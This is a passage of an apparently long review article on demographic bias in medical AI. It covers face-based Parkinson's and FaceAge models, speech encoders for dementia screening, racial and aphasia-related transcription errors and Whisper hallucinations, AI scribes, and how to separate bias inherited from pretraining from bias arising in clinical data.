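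The problem remains in newer work. *Parkinson's disease assessment with selfie video via feature engineering and explainable AI*, from September 2026, used OpenFace to measure the faces of 20 patients and 20 healthy people in Thailand. Its best model, which used videos of people smiling, was 77% accurate and depended most on the lips and the corners of the mouth. Asgarian and colleagues found that landmarks on the mouth were among those most affected by dementia. Teeth may also matter. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* links a mouth movement to lower scores on a cognitive test, but notes that dental problems could have influenced the result.

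The Thai study's 77% accuracy is for all 40 participants combined. In a larger study, Adnan and colleagues filmed 1,059 people, 256 of them with Parkinson's, and reached about 88% accuracy. Labeling everyone healthy would have been 76% accurate. Neither study's overall accuracy shows whether the errors fall mainly on older people, who are the most likely to use such a test.

### FaceAge and cancer

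FaceAge estimates a person's age from a photograph, on the theory that patients who look older than they are may be in worse health. Bontempi, Zalay and colleagues (*FaceAge, a deep learning system to estimate biological age from face photographs*, 2025) trained it on 56,304 images from IMDB-WIKI, a collection of celebrity photographs, and on no patients. They checked by hand only the photographs of people aged 60 or over, the age range of most of their cancer patients, and the average error in that range was 4.1 years.

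Among 4,906 cancer patients in Maastricht, a model's estimate that a patient looked ten years older was associated with a death rate about 15% higher, after adjustment for actual age, sex and type of tumour. The estimates were therefore useful for patients even though the model had been trained only on celebrities.

FaceAge uses the difference between sick and healthy faces as its signal, which makes errors harder to identify. The cancer patients looked 4.8 years older, relative to their actual ages, than a comparison group of 535 people. That group had benign tumours or ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast condition found almost entirely in women, so it probably had a higher proportion of women than the cancer group. Some of the 4.8-year difference could therefore reflect how FaceAge handles women's faces. The survival analysis adjusted for sex, so it doesn't have this weakness.

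There is little evidence on whether the face-age model performs equally well across races. In The Star's *AI tool uses selfies to predict biological age and cancer survival* (2025), the developer Raymond Mak said that preliminary checks had found no significant racial bias. Scimex's *Training AI to predict a cancer patient's biological age* lists possible racial or ethnic bias among the developers' ethical concerns. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, an April 2026 study of lung cancer patients, states that about 45% of the people in the model's development data were white. That figure is hard to check because IMDB-WIKI has no known racial breakdown. The lung cancer patients were mostly white, and the researchers could not rule out unequal performance.

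Suppose FaceAge made one group look three years too old. If ten extra years of FaceAge correspond to a 15% higher death rate, this error would raise a patient's estimated rate by only about 4%. The effect would be larger if doctors were warned about every patient who looked at least ten years too old. Lee, Haugg and colleagues study patients whose FaceAge differs greatly from their actual age in *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification*. If these differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of six years, about 5% of patients would trigger the warning. Shifting the curve up by three years would raise that to 12%, more than doubling the number of warnings for the affected group.

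*A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs* found that AI systems underestimated the ages of older faces more than humans did, most clearly for people in their 70s. If FaceAge does the same, its estimates will make some frail patients in their 70s seem healthier than they are.

Comparing a patient's face with earlier photographs could avoid some of these errors. Harvard Gazette's *Predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026) reports that patients whose faces appeared to age more slowly during treatment tended to survive longer. If FaceAge overestimates a woman's age by three years both before and after treatment, the error cancels out when doctors calculate the change, unless treatment alters her face in a way that the model judges differently in her group than in others.

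The developers have been training a second version on 20,000 patients. A newer face-age model starts from an encoder pretrained without labels on more than 40 million internet photographs, then learns age from ten public collections, including IMDB-WIKI. The larger encoder may capture the faces of old and ill people better, but checking whether it does so equally well for everyone requires results broken down by age, sex and race.

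## Voice models in dementia screening and clinical transcription

Dementia changes how people sound and which words they choose. Ng and colleagues note that people in the early and middle stages of Alzheimer's disease struggle to find words and use less specific ones, and that signs of this appear in both the audio and the transcript. A screening tool can therefore use a speech encoder's embeddings, a transcript, or both. With either input, it can misjudge patients whose voices the software handles badly. Hospitals now also use speech recognition to write medical notes, so bad transcripts can mislead doctors directly.

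### Healthy women flagged as impaired

In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 229 people describing a standard picture, 139 with Alzheimer's disease and 90 who were cognitively healthy. The researchers compared embeddings from a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, pretrained on the LibriSpeech audiobook collection, with two older sets of voice features that involve no pretraining. One was 40 numbers summarising the sound's spectrum (MFCCs), and the other was a standard set of 88 measurements, such as pitch and loudness (eGeMAPS). They trained classifiers on 70% of the people and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this for five random splits.

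The dataset had more patients than healthy people and more women than men, so the researchers also drew two smaller datasets from it, one balanced by diagnosis and one by both diagnosis and sex. The table gives the best classifier's average of sensitivity and specificity, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Description of the voice | All 229 people | Balanced by diagnosis (180) | Balanced by diagnosis and sex (156) |
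|---|---|---|---|
| MFCCs | 63.4% | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| eGeMAPS | 49.7% | 50.7% | 47.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0, layer 9 | 80.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |

The pretrained encoder was the most useful, but it led to more false positives among healthy women than healthy men. When the researchers trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, on layer 9 using all the data, it wrongly flagged about one in three healthy women (68% specificity) and one in seven healthy men (86% specificity).

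Part of that 18-point gap may come from the clinical data. In the full dataset, 66% of the women and 52% of the men were patients, so the classifier may have learned a spurious correlation between women's voices and dementia. This would also explain why it correctly identified 83% of the female patients but 76% of the male patients. In the fully balanced data, sensitivity was 74% for both sexes, but specificity was still 13 points lower for women.

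AUC in the balanced data was 0.769 for women and 0.824 for men. Gulzar and colleagues conclude from this that the embeddings separate sick from healthy people less well among women than among men. They think the encoder probably inherited this weakness from imbalanced pretraining data such as LibriSpeech.

### Did the gap come from audiobooks?

LibriSpeech is unlikely to cause an accuracy gap between women and men. It appears nearly balanced by gender, and in experiments by Meng and colleagues, a much smaller share of women's speech than that was enough to close the gap.

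The study also cannot show whether the encoder caused the difference between women and men, because Gulzar and colleagues broke down the results by group only for wav2vec 2.0. If a classifier using MFCCs also flagged more healthy women, pretraining could not be the main explanation. In the Parkinson's study described earlier, features without pretraining had the largest gaps between the sexes.

The gap also depends on the choice of layer and classifier. The researchers repeated the analysis with layer 10 and a small neural network, which had similar overall accuracy.

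| Data | Specificity, layer 9: men | Women | Specificity, layer 10: men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 229 people | 86% | 68% | 75% | 78% |
| Balanced by diagnosis | 85% | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Balanced by diagnosis and sex | 86% | 73% | 82% | 70% |

With features from layer 10, the model performed slightly better for women than for men on the full data and equally well for both on the data balanced by diagnosis. A lasting defect in how the encoder represents women's voices should not disappear from one layer to the next, although the change of classifier may also have affected the result.

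Chance is a simpler explanation. The fully balanced dataset has 39 healthy women, and a test split holds about 12 of them, so each woman's result shifts the group's rate by about eight percentage points, and a 13-point gap amounts to one or two people. Averaging over five splits helps, but the splits reuse the same women, and the study's significance tests overstate the certainty of the result. Even if the researchers had tested all 39 healthy women and all 39 healthy men once, a 13-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way.

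Age could also produce a gap of this kind. Among the healthy people in the fully balanced data, 18 women and 14 men were over 65. Flagging everyone over 65, without using the recordings, would correctly classify 64% of the healthy men and 54% of the healthy women, a gap of 10 percentage points. Speech encoders capture considerable information about a speaker's age, so the classifier may have partly relied on it.

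Other researchers have found that age can account for nearly all of a dementia model's apparent accuracy. In *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening*, Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained audio model on recordings of 73 people with dementia and 148 healthy people. The model had an AUC of 0.895, while a simple model given only each person's age and sex had an AUC of 0.905.

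Among people aged 60 to 80, the audio model outperformed the simple model (0.809 vs. 0.598). But 70 of the 73 people with dementia came from Canada and none of the healthy people did, so the model may have picked up differences between recording sites.

In the wav2vec 2.0 study, AUC was 0.831 for people over 65 and 0.746 for younger people. This doesn't fit a shortage of old voices in the pretraining data either, since that would be expected to lower the AUC for older people. The clinical data are a more likely cause, because the balanced dataset had twice as many older patients as younger ones (52 and 26). The study is good evidence that wav2vec 2.0 embeddings help detect dementia. It is also a reason to test for a gap between the sexes in a larger group, though it is weak evidence that pretraining caused one.

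### Errors by race

Racial gaps in transcription are better documented. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The services got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the Black speakers' samples, compared with fewer than 2% of the white speakers', according to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*.

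The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar can't explain it. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) cites later work that also identified pronunciation as the main problem. Many researchers blame a shortage of Black speakers in the training data, which is plausible, but tests of finished products can't confirm it. *Gender Shades* has the same limitation.

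Later tests included more groups. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) describes a study of four varieties of English from the Pacific Northwest. Errors were lowest for white speakers and increased, in order, for speakers of African American English, Yakama English (spoken by members of a Native American nation) and Chicano English. The paper also describes a study in which systems did worst for women who spoke minority dialects, whereas the 2020 study found the highest error rates among African American men.

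A more recent comparison found a smaller racial gap. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial services on interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Word error rates were 4.9 percentage points higher for African American than for white speakers, after adjustment for aphasia, age, sex, education, pauses and background noise. The gap found in 2020 was 16 points, without adjustment. The services may have improved since then, but the speakers and tasks also differed. The researchers made the transcripts in October 2023, so newer systems could do better still.

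### Nurses and patients at home

Interviews are easier to transcribe than medical conversations, where people interrupt each other and answer in one or two words. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded nurses visiting patients at home in New York and compared automatic transcripts of the patients' speech with transcripts made carefully by people. The table gives median word error rates.

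| System | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's general service | 33% | 50% |
| Amazon's medical service | 37% | 54% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 72% | 75% |

Both Amazon gaps were statistically significant, but they are less certain than they appear because the tests treat each utterance as independent. The 860 utterances compared came from only ten of the 35 Black and white patients the study recruited, five in each group, so one patient with an unusual voice or accent could affect nearly a hundred of them.

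Longer utterances were easier to transcribe, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the average was about 13 words in both groups.

Whisper's gap was small and not statistically significant, but only because it transcribed everyone's speech poorly. Some of its errors may have come from the separate software the researchers used to identify who was speaking. If that software assigned a patient's correctly transcribed word to the nurse, the word counted as an error in the patient's transcript. The researchers used a different method for Amazon's services, so the comparison between companies is rough.

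Amazon's general transcription service also exaggerated both positive and negative emotion in the patients' words, more so for Black patients. A depression model that counted emotional words would therefore use distorted data about those patients. Error rates for drug names and other medical terms were higher for white patients, but there were only 21 such terms in all.

The same research programme later tested Amazon's general service on about 4,000 utterances of at least four words. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025) reports a word error rate of 26% for visits by clinicians and 19% for phone calls with research assistants, although the sound quality was similar. Visits contained more short utterances, for which the rate was 39%. The figures aren't broken down by race, but they suggest that a group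 that tends to give brief answers would get worse transcripts even if the software handled their accents perfectly.

### Speakers with aphasia

All six transcription services that Mei and colleagues tested had higher word error rates for people with aphasia, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The average rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 12% for those with the mildest type and 31% for those with the most severe. The services' ranking also changed with severity, with Whisper third best for the mildest type and worst for the most severe. A clinic that chose a service by its overall accuracy could therefore pick one that works poorly for the patients who need it most.

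Whisper also sometimes writes whole sentences that nobody spoke. Researchers call this hallucination, and word error rates don't show it. A speaker in one recording described falling ill with a virus, and Whisper added that the patient had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics," a drug that doesn't exist.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper's transcripts contain invented text. They ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper in the spring of 2023, then ran them again. Invented text usually changed between runs, so they checked by hand the recordings whose two transcripts differed. This method misses invented text that was the same in both runs.

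"Careless Whisper" found invented text in OpenAI's Whisper transcripts for 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. The gap was slightly larger, 1.8% against 1.1%, when the groups were matched by age, sex, race, education and other traits. The study classified 38% of the transcripts with invented text as harmful because the text described violence, made up names, relationships or illnesses, or imitated an authority such as a newscaster.

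Rates of 1% or 2% add up over a conversation. If a patient spoke for long enough to fill 45 such recordings, and inventions occurred independently, the chance of at least one invention at the 2023 rates would be 54% for a patient with aphasia and 42% for a patient without it.

Pauses probably explain part of the difference. On average, recordings of people with aphasia had no detectable voice for 41% of their length, compared with 15% for other people. In a statistical model that also included age, sex and the number of words spoken, a difference of that size raised the odds of invented text by about 28%. Aphasia itself raised them by a further 44%, although that estimate was less certain.

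Whisper predicts each word from the audio and the words it has already written. During a long pause, the audio contains little information, so the preceding text has more influence on the next word. Some of the invented text resembles online video captions, such as "Thank you for watching!" This suggests that it comes from the internet transcripts in Whisper's training data, as did the false speaker names that its developers had to remove.

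If so, this is a clearer case of inherited bias than the dementia study. Aphasia lengthens pauses, but pauses alone don't produce invented sentences. Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text through services from five other companies, and none produced comparable inventions. The comparison is tilted a little against Whisper, because the researchers had selected recordings on which it failed. It also can't separate the effect of Whisper's training data from the effect of its design.

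### Invented text since 2023

OpenAI reduced the problem quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still led to invented text. Nine of those 12 were of people with aphasia, a larger share than before.

Mei and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their larger set of recordings, which they had transcribed two months earlier. They confirmed 56 cases of invented text, all from Whisper. Of these, 53 (95%) were for speakers with aphasia, who accounted for 70% of the recordings. When the researchers edited some recordings, for example by adding seconds of silence, they found 85 cases for speakers with aphasia and 65 for the others. This supports the idea that silence triggers invented text but suggests that it isn't the only cause.

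Whisper large-v3 still often writes text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which it did so for 40.3% of audio clips without speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% on a different set of clips. Clips without speech are a harder test than recordings of a patient who pauses, so these rates don't apply to medical conversations.

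Aparin and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could detect signs that the model would invent text. These signs appeared in the encoder's internal values, especially in its deeper layers, before the decoder wrote anything. By adjusting those values, they cut the rate of invented text from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

A modified version of Whisper did better on patients' speech. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) reports that the model added no harmful made-up text to its transcripts of the aphasia recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, although it got stuck repeating itself on ten of them.

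### AI note-taking tools

Invented text matters more when it enters a medical record. An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to write the doctor's note. In 2024 the Associated Press interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers about text invented by Whisper, and Fortune (2024) carried the report. Mei and colleagues cite the same investigation when they report that Nabla, a scribe built on Whisper, had transcribed over seven million medical visits.

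AI scribes make mistakes even in straightforward consultations. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) compared six of them for primary care. The scribes recorded most of the conversation accurately, but none was consistently free of errors and all six omitted information.

Speech recognition software is especially prone to losing short answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of clinical studies, reports that more than 94% of "yes/no" cues were transcribed incorrectly or omitted. If a nurse asks about chest pain and the software drops the patient's "mm-hm", the note may not mention chest pain but will still read smoothly, so a doctor is less likely to notice the error than if the transcript were garbled.

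Little evidence exists on whether the notes are worse for some groups. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) warns that they may be less accurate for Black patients, but infers this from the 2020 study of speech recognition. The inference is reasonable, but it may not hold for a given tool. The language model could correct transcription errors from context or turn them into confident false statements.

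*Beyond Time Saved* (2026) notes that most published evaluations of AI scribes involved mainly English-speaking patients in simple consultations. It adds that doctors' notes are unequal too, since they more often describe patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatising terms. A fair test would therefore compare a scribe's notes with doctors' notes as well as with a perfect record.

Some errors that affect patients unequally begin before any software is involved. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) simulated consultations in English and Spanish in which the interpreter made mistakes. The AI scribes copied those mistakes into the notes, in patterns that varied with the speaker and the type of error. Even a scribe with perfect speech recognition in both languages could therefore write a worse note for a patient who needs an interpreter.

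### From a transcript to a diagnosis

A transcript that accurately conveys a patient's meaning may still be unsuitable for dementia screening if it leaves out hesitations and repetitions that might indicate dementia. Suppose a patient says, "The, um, the boy is, the boy is taking a cookie," and the software writes, "The boy is taking a cookie." The transcript omits five of the patient's 11 words, so its error rate is 45% when measured against everything the patient said, but zero when measured against a tidied version.

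Most of the transcription services that Mei and colleagues tested removed filler words such as "um," but Amazon's did not. Whisper performed better than Amazon's service when the reference transcripts were almost unedited, and worse when they were thoroughly cleaned. All six people with aphasia who gave a preference wanted the cleanest version, which they felt best expressed what they meant. However, a clinician looking for signs of illness may need a transcript that keeps all the filler words.

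Even transcription software that keeps hesitations often gets them wrong. In the home visits that Zolnoori and colleagues recorded, Amazon's general service had error rates of about 65% for both filler words and repetitions. The study's results section reports higher error rates on filler words for Black patients, but its discussion section contradicts this, stating that the systems detected these words better in Black patients' speech.

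Language can make a much larger difference than race did in these studies. *The Voice of Equity*, the multilingual dementia study, used Whisper to transcribe recordings from 2,058 people and checked a sample in each language.

| Language | Share of speakers | Transcripts checked | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 80% | 83 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | about 17.5% | 36 | 0.35 |
| Mandarin | about 2% | 9 | 0.86 |

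One of the study's two models combines a speech encoder's embedding of the recording with a text encoder's embedding of the transcript. For a Spanish speaker who says 60 words, the text encoder would receive a transcript with about 21 errors, compared with eight for an English speaker. The errors could make a healthy person seem incoherent or hide the vague wording of someone who is ill, so the word error rate alone doesn't predict which mistake the model will make.

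Both models were less accurate for Spanish speakers than for English speakers. Only one of them takes transcripts as input, so errors in that input can't be the whole explanation. Transcription errors could still have affected both models, because the researchers also used automatic transcripts to separate patients' speech from clinicians'. If the software attributed a clinician's fluent question to a patient, the clinician's voice would have gone into the patient's audio.

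The Mandarin figure is the least reliable of the three. It comes from nine recordings. Written Chinese also has no spaces between words, so the result depends partly on how the software divides the text. Mei and colleagues recommend counting wrong characters rather than wrong words for such languages.

The Mandarin speakers also all had mild cognitive impairment. A model could classify them all correctly by learning to associate unreadable transcripts with mild impairment, but it would then flag every healthy Mandarin speaker who came to the clinic.

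## How to tell where a gap comes from

The multilingual dementia models were less accurate for Spanish speakers than for English speakers. Their encoders may have learned from too little Spanish, or the clinical dataset may have included too few Spanish speakers. The Spanish transcripts were also worse, and doctors may have diagnosed those patients less reliably. Any of these would lower the measured accuracy for Spanish speakers, so researchers can't identify the cause from the gap alone. They have to change one possible cause, keep the others fixed, and see whether the gap changes.

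### Four tests

The most direct way to look for inherited bias is to swap the encoder and train the same kind of clinical model on the same patients. If the gap changes by more than chance can explain, the encoders affect it, but not necessarily through their pretraining data, because two downloaded encoders usually also differ in size, design and training method. If the gap stays the same, the encoders may still share a weakness, such as too few old faces in their pretraining data.

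A control without a pretrained encoder helps to rule out a shared weakness. It can use conventional measurements, as in the Parkinson's study of held vowels, or a network trained from scratch. *Does Data-Efficient Generalization Exacerbate Bias in Foundation Models?* (2024) uses the second kind, comparing an encoder pretrained on 904,170 retinal photographs, none from South America, with the same network trained from scratch on Brazilian patients. The control's gap is informative only if the control is reasonably accurate.

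Researchers can also vary the mix of patients while keeping the encoder and the number of patients fixed. If the gap shrinks, better patient data can reduce it. That doesn't prove that the old patient data caused it, since the new data may be making up for a weak encoder.

The cleanest test of pretraining is to train several encoders in the same way but deliberately vary the mix of data, as Meng and colleagues did with men's and women's speech. Zhou (2025), in *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models*, pretrained one retinal encoder on images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. Zhou found performance gaps between age groups but little effect of sex or ethnicity. However, the two collections differ in more than ancestry, because the London images came from eye patients and the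 Shanghai images from people having physical examinations.

In all these tests, the method of adaptation has to stay the same. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) compared eight pretrained networks on a benchmark for pneumonia in children. Switching from a frozen encoder to full fine-tuning changed the AUC by 0.044 on average, while the spread between the networks was only 0.026. A team that froze one encoder and fine-tuned another could easily mistake the effect of the training method for a difference between encoders.

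Probing the embeddings for race or sex cannot replace these tests. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026), Gupta, Stanley and colleagues froze one encoder and trained different classifiers on its layers. Classifiers trained on the early layers had the largest performance gaps between groups, even though those layers held the least information about race.

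### An invented example with four gaps

Suppose a test catches 90% of the sick patients in group A and 70% in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Researchers have two encoders of the same design, one pretrained mostly on group A (the skewed encoder) and one on equal numbers from both groups (the balanced encoder). They also have two clinical datasets of the same size, one with 10% of its patients from group B (skewed) and one with 50% (balanced). They train a model for each of the four combinations of encoder and dataset, then evaluate all four on the same new patients.

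The first row of the table gives their invented results. The other rows show the gaps they would expect if a single cause produced the whole difference.

| | Skewed encoder, skewed patients | Skewed encoder, balanced patients | Balanced encoder, skewed patients | Balanced encoder, balanced patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented results | 20 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Pretraining mix only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
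| Clinical mix only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Neither mix | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With skewed patients, replacing the encoder cuts the gap from 20 points to 10. With balanced patients, it cuts the gap only from 8 to 5. The encoder's contribution is therefore 10 points at a hospital with skewed data and 3 points at one with balanced data, and no single figure is right for both. The difference between the two contributions measures how far good patient data make up for a skewed encoder:

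(20 − 10) − (8 − 5) = 7 points

If this were zero, the two causes would simply add up.

The last 5 points of the gap remain when both the encoder and the patients are balanced. They could come from the disease, the labels, the recordings, or something that both encoders lack. Suppose the researchers then train a control model on the balanced patients without a pretrained encoder. If it is about as accurate overall and also has a 5-point gap, something missing from both encoders is less likely to be the cause.

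### Encoders and patients interact in real data

Sharma crossed encoders with clinical datasets by testing the same three encoders on two collections of eye photographs, PAPILA and ODIR-5K. The table shows how much AUC for detecting glaucoma fell after information about age and sex was removed. The healthy people in PAPILA are younger than the patients, whereas age is only weakly related to glaucoma in ODIR-5K.

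| Encoder | Pretraining images | Loss on PAPILA | Loss on ODIR-5K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | Retinal | 0.057 | 0.022 |
| DINOv2 | General | 0.090 | 0.008 |
| Dual-IFM | Retinal | 0.032 | 0.021 |

All three encoders lost more on PAPILA than on ODIR-5K, so the clinical data mattered. But DINOv2 had the largest loss on PAPILA and the smallest on ODIR-5K, which suggests that an encoder's ranking on one set of patients may not hold on another. The ranking on PAPILA is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. These figures measure reliance on age and sex, not gaps in accuracy.

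In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of two encoders to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays. They trained separate versions of each encoder on only people under 60 and on only older people, and also varied the number of positive examples. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when most of the top-scoring X-rays show the condition.

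With 100 positive examples, an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays scored 0.64 after training on older people and 0.60 after training on younger people. With 500, training on younger people gave the higher score, about 0.67 compared with 0.66. For an encoder pretrained on general images, more examples shifted the advantage towards training on older people. The best patients to recruit therefore seemed to depend on both the encoder and the size of the dataset, although the confidence intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

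### X-ray encoders tested on the same patients

The largest comparisons of encoders use chest X-rays. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) examined a Google encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, most of them from India. They trained three classifiers on its frozen embeddings of 76,205 X-rays and compared them with a conventional network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned on the same X-rays. They resampled the test set of 38,240 X-rays to balance race, age and disease rates across groups.

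Each model's score was its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. The frozen encoder scored 7% to 8% lower for women than the average across groups when recognising normal X-rays, and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients when detecting fluid around the lungs. The conventional network had smaller gaps.

The table shows the results for normal X-rays, at a threshold where each model wrongly called about 20% of abnormal X-rays normal.

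| Model | Normal X-rays recognised, women | Men | AUC, women | AUC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 78% | 82% | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Frozen encoder, linear classifier | 76% | 82% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Frozen encoder, three hidden layers | 74% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Frozen encoder, five hidden layers | 73% | 81% | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The gap in recognised X-rays grew from 4 points to between 6 and 9 with the frozen encoder, but the AUC gap was 0.02 for every model, so whether the encoder made things worse for women depends on the measure.

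The comparison also changed both the pretraining and whether the encoder was frozen. Google offered the encoder only through a service that returned embeddings, so outsiders couldn't fine-tune it. Glocker and colleagues think that freezing may partly explain the gaps. They say they couldn't identify exactly where the bias came from because they knew too little about the pretraining data.

*How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* (Khan, Afzal and colleagues, 2023) used the same patients but fine-tuned all the weights of six encoders. Four had the same design, and of these, two were pretrained on everyday photographs and two on chest X-rays. The X-ray encoders were more accurate overall but had larger gaps between groups, and one had a larger racial gap than a network trained from scratch. This is good evidence that pretraining can affect gaps even after full fine-tuning.

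More X-ray pretraining seemed to narrow the gaps. When the researchers pretrained one type of encoder on two X-ray collections instead of only the smaller one, its racial gap in AUC fell from 3.09 points to 2.82, and its gap between the sexes fell from 1.58 to 1.29.

Khan and colleagues then balanced the fine-tuning data by race. The gaps shrank but did not disappear, and the researchers attribute the rest mainly to pretraining. That goes too far, because balancing the patients doesn't correct unequal labels or make a disease look the same in every group. Only a difference between encoders fine-tuned on the same balanced data points to pretraining. All six encoders did worse for women, and a cause outside pretraining could explain that just as well. Balancing also made the dataset much smaller. The original had 5,596 X-rays of Black patients, so a set split equally among three racial groups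 would have about 16,800 X-rays instead of 76,205.

Labels can affect a gap about as much as the choice of encoder does. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues analyzed 243,331 chest X-rays and measured how often models called an abnormal X-ray normal. They trained each model twice, once with labels that a rule-based program extracted from radiologists' reports and once with labels from a large language model. The table gives the difference in this error rate between Black and white patients, in percentage points.

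| Model | Rule-based labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional supervised network | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| RadDino encoder | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Google's encoder | 6.6 | 5.4 |

Changing the labels reduced the gap by 1.2 to 1.7 points, while the best and worst models differed by 1.9 points with the original labels. If the researchers also used the new labels for testing, some of the improvement may come from measuring errors more accurately. The gap for the conventional network could plausibly be from 5.5 to 8.8 points, so the study gives little reason to think any model was fairer than the others.

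Age gaps are often larger. Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, in *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested three encoders on 1.3 million X-rays. The rates of missed abnormalities in the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.7 points with one encoder and 8.4 with another, but the gaps between age groups reached 27.8 points. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* tested three encoders on chest CT scans and found underdiagnosis rates of 63% to 80% for patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% for those aged 75 to 90.

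A gap that appears with every encoder could come from a shortage they all share or, more simply, from a difference in how common the disease is in each group. If young people have a disease less often, a model may reasonably give them lower scores. With the same threshold for all ages, it will then miss a larger share of the young people who are ill, even if its encoder captures their scans well.

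### When the encoder matters most

Some of the disagreement about inherited bias comes from differences between the experiments. Wang and Russakovsky think that Salman and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they froze layers of their models. That explanation fits the yellow-square results but not those for age and sex, where the bias survived full fine-tuning. Wang and Russakovsky froze no layers and describe their results as an upper bound on what fine-tuning can achieve.

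Alloula and colleagues found that changing the mix of patients had up to ten times as much effect on a group's results when they trained whole networks as when they trained only the last layer and froze the rest. A hospital that freezes its encoder may therefore gain much less from recruiting a better mix of patients.

Enough data can correct some biases even when the encoder is frozen. Wang and Russakovsky cite work by Kirichenko and colleagues, who overcame spurious correlations by retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparable experiments used about 130,000 celebrity photographs, far more than most of Wang and Russakovsky's. The last layer can learn to ignore a misleading feature, but it can't add one that the encoder lacks, so freezing the encoder is probably a bigger problem for underrepresentation than for spurious correlation.

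How visible a feature is also matters, as it did for eyebags and earrings in the celebrity photographs. Inherited bias should thus be largest when a team freezes the encoder, has few patients and is looking for a subtle disease, and smallest when it fine-tunes every weight on thousands of patients with an obvious sign of disease. Screening for early dementia with a frozen speech encoder and 237 people is close to the worst case.

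Full fine-tuning doesn't always make a model fairer, because it also lets the model adapt more to skewed clinical data. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) found that fine-tuning generally narrowed age and gender gaps for one encoder but widened them for the others.

### How many patients a test needs

Most clinical face and voice datasets are too small to measure a gap reliably, let alone find its cause. If a test catches a share p₁ of sick people in one group and p₂ in another, the number of sick people needed in each group is about

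n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For sensitivities of 80% and 70%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

If one group makes up 10% of sick people, a study that recruits at random would need about 2,900 sick people to include 290 from that group. Detecting a smaller difference, between 80% and 75%, takes about 1,090 sick people in each group.

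The dementia test set in *SpeechDx* has 46 people, sick and healthy combined. Large datasets can also have too few cases of rarer conditions. The test set that Glocker and colleagues used has only 146 X-rays of Black patients with a collapsed lung, and some of those may be of the same person.

Researchers need a different sample-size calculation to show that a new encoder reduces a gap, because they have to compare two gaps. Suppose the new encoder raises sensitivity from 70% to 80% in group B and leaves it at 80% in group A. Testing each encoder on different people would require about 540 sick people from each group for each encoder. Testing both encoders on the same people requires far fewer, because only patients who get different results from the two encoders affect the comparison. If 15% of the sick patients in each group get different results, about 230 from each group are enough.

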